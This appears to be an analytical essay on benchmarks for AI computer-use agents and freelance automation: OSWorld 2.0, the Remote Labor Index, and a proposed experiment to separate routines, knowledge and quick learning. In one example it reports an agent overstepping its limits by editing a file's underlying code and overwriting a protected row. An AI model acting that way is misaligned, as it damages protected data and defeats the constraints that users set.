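If one ability determined success at everything, people and agents would probably find roughly the same tasks difficult. *OSWorld 2.0* compares how difficult its tasks are for each, measuring difficulty for people by the time a skilled person needs and difficulty for agents by the average partial score of five models.

| Time for a skilled person | Easy for agents (above 0.7) | Hard for agents (below 0.3) |
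|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | Not listed | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | Not listed | 76.3% |

Tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, but few of the tasks that people finish quickly are easy for agents. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots may click where the pop-up used to be.

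The percentages for quick tasks are rough. Only about 30% of the 108 tasks take a person less than an hour, so the group under 30 minutes must be small. Averaging over five models also makes tasks look harder than they are for the best model.

Many failures have little to do with particular software. In one task, the agent must approve purchase orders and record them in a spreadsheet. While it works, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one manager's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. In other tasks, agents forgot a file format specified in the instructions, or submitted an expense claim without checking it for missing details.

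People need to remember instructions, notice changes and check results in nearly every kind of work. Knowing more menus would not help an agent that fails to do these things. These failures are therefore evidence that long computer tasks test widely useful abilities, and that the agents of mid-2026 were weak in them. Short tasks require much less of these abilities, so an agent can score well without them.

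In a more controlled comparison, Aggarwal and colleagues varied only how much Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned. On 50 OSWorld tasks, it scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort. On 52 longer tasks from OSWorld 2.0, going from low to medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9%. GPT-6 Astra also reached 91.6% on the short tasks and scored up to 76.9% on the long ones. These scores include partial credit, so they can't be compared with completion rates. But they show that the longer tasks depend much more on whatever extra reasoning provides, even though the agent uses the same screen, mouse and keyboard for both.

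### Mathematics and paid work

A model that can solve open problems in mathematics can't be assumed to handle routine office tasks, although a person with that ability could almost certainly learn to file an expense claim. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and had withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of an error. In the same autumn, released models still failed to complete more than half of OSWorld 2.0.

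The comparison is between different models. The mathematics results come from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, so the model made no reported progress on most of them. Still, success at very difficult intellectual work doesn't guarantee reliable office work. One likely reason is that a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it and doesn't change partway through, as an office task can when a new email arrives. Developers can also check many proofs automatically and use the results for training.

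Paid freelance work is a better test of whether computer skills carry over to useful jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animination and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, an average of at least 25 hours each, and cost more than $140,000 in total. People compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. Scale Labs, which helped create the index, uses the majority vote of three judges and reports 94.4% agreement.

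When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, which The Decoder reported, covered only 218 of the projects.)

Fable 5 scored only 2.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on OSWorld, but it produced acceptable work on nearly twice as many freelance projects. Both tests ranked the models in the same order, as a general factor would predict, but the OSWorld scores were a poor guide to the size of the gap and no guide to how often a client would accept the work. Part of the gap on freelance projects may be due to Fable 5's larger budget, which was $150 per project compared with $50 for the other models. The freelance test also sets a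 much higher standard than OSWorld. For example, an engagement ring that Fable 5 designed looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but the way it held the stone was still unprofessional.

Time horizons aren't a useful measure for these projects, because the models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. In minutes, they could finish digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a professional can do quickly. This makes METR's factor of 50 harder to interpret, because it depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude.

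Even a perfect score on the index would leave some doubt about whether the ability carries over to real jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that projects in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to work out what needs to be done before starting.

### Routines, knowledge or quick learning

An agent may succeed on a computer task because it has practised that kind of task in that program, because it has broad knowledge of how software usually works, such as where to find the Save command, or because it can learn an unfamiliar program quickly by trying things out. Practised routines carry over least to other tasks and programs. Broad knowledge carries over to any program that follows the usual conventions, and quick learning can carry over even to programs that don't. Quick learning is also the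 closest of the three to intelligence as Chollet defines it.

Researchers can't use ordinary benchmark scores to tell these explanations apart, because OSWorld's programs are old and widely documented. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual, but adds that outsiders can't see a model's training data and so don't know what is unusual for it. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing new programs and keeping them secret.

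For example, a team could write 20 small office programs, each in two versions that do the same job with the same data. In the ordinary version of a program for booking a village hall, the user picks a date and presses Save. In the unusual version, a booking takes effect only after the user closes the previous day's accounts, and the screen doesn't show this rule. A user can discover it by making a booking, seeing that it has vanished, and trying something else.

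Each agent would first attempt a task without practice. It would then get five practice attempts with different data, keeping its notes and memory, before a final test on new tasks in the same program. A second copy of the agent would take the final test without practice. People who had never seen the programs would follow the same procedure, to show how much practice normally helps.

| Main source of success | Ordinary version, no practice | Unusual version, no practice | Effect of practice on the unusual version |
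|---|---|---|---|
| Routines for particular programs | Poor | Poor | Small |
| Broad knowledge of software | Good | Poor | Small |
| Quick learning | Varies | Poor at first | Large, including on new tasks |

A real agent would probably show a mixture, so the sizes of the differences would matter more than a pass or fail. The harness would have to preserve the agent's memory, for the reason the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. The team would also need many programs rather than many tasks in a few programs. If the benefit of practice varied between programs with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 20 programs would have a standard error of $25/\sqrt{20} \approx 5.6$ points. A true benefit of less than about 11 points would be hard to distinguish from zero.

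Researchers have run parts of this experiment. In OS-Omni, the best agents did better than people on the Android and web tasks, most of which use newly written programs. This is good evidence that agents know more than routines for particular programs. But the new programs probably followed familiar conventions, and the agents had no practice attempts, so broad knowledge could explain the result.

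The evidence on quick learning is mixed. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness preserved its reasoning. This is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar system within a session. Learning from one session to the next may be harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. By July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from experience. An office worker who uses the same program every day needs to learn across sessions, and an agent that can't would have to rediscover the village hall's hidden rule in each one.
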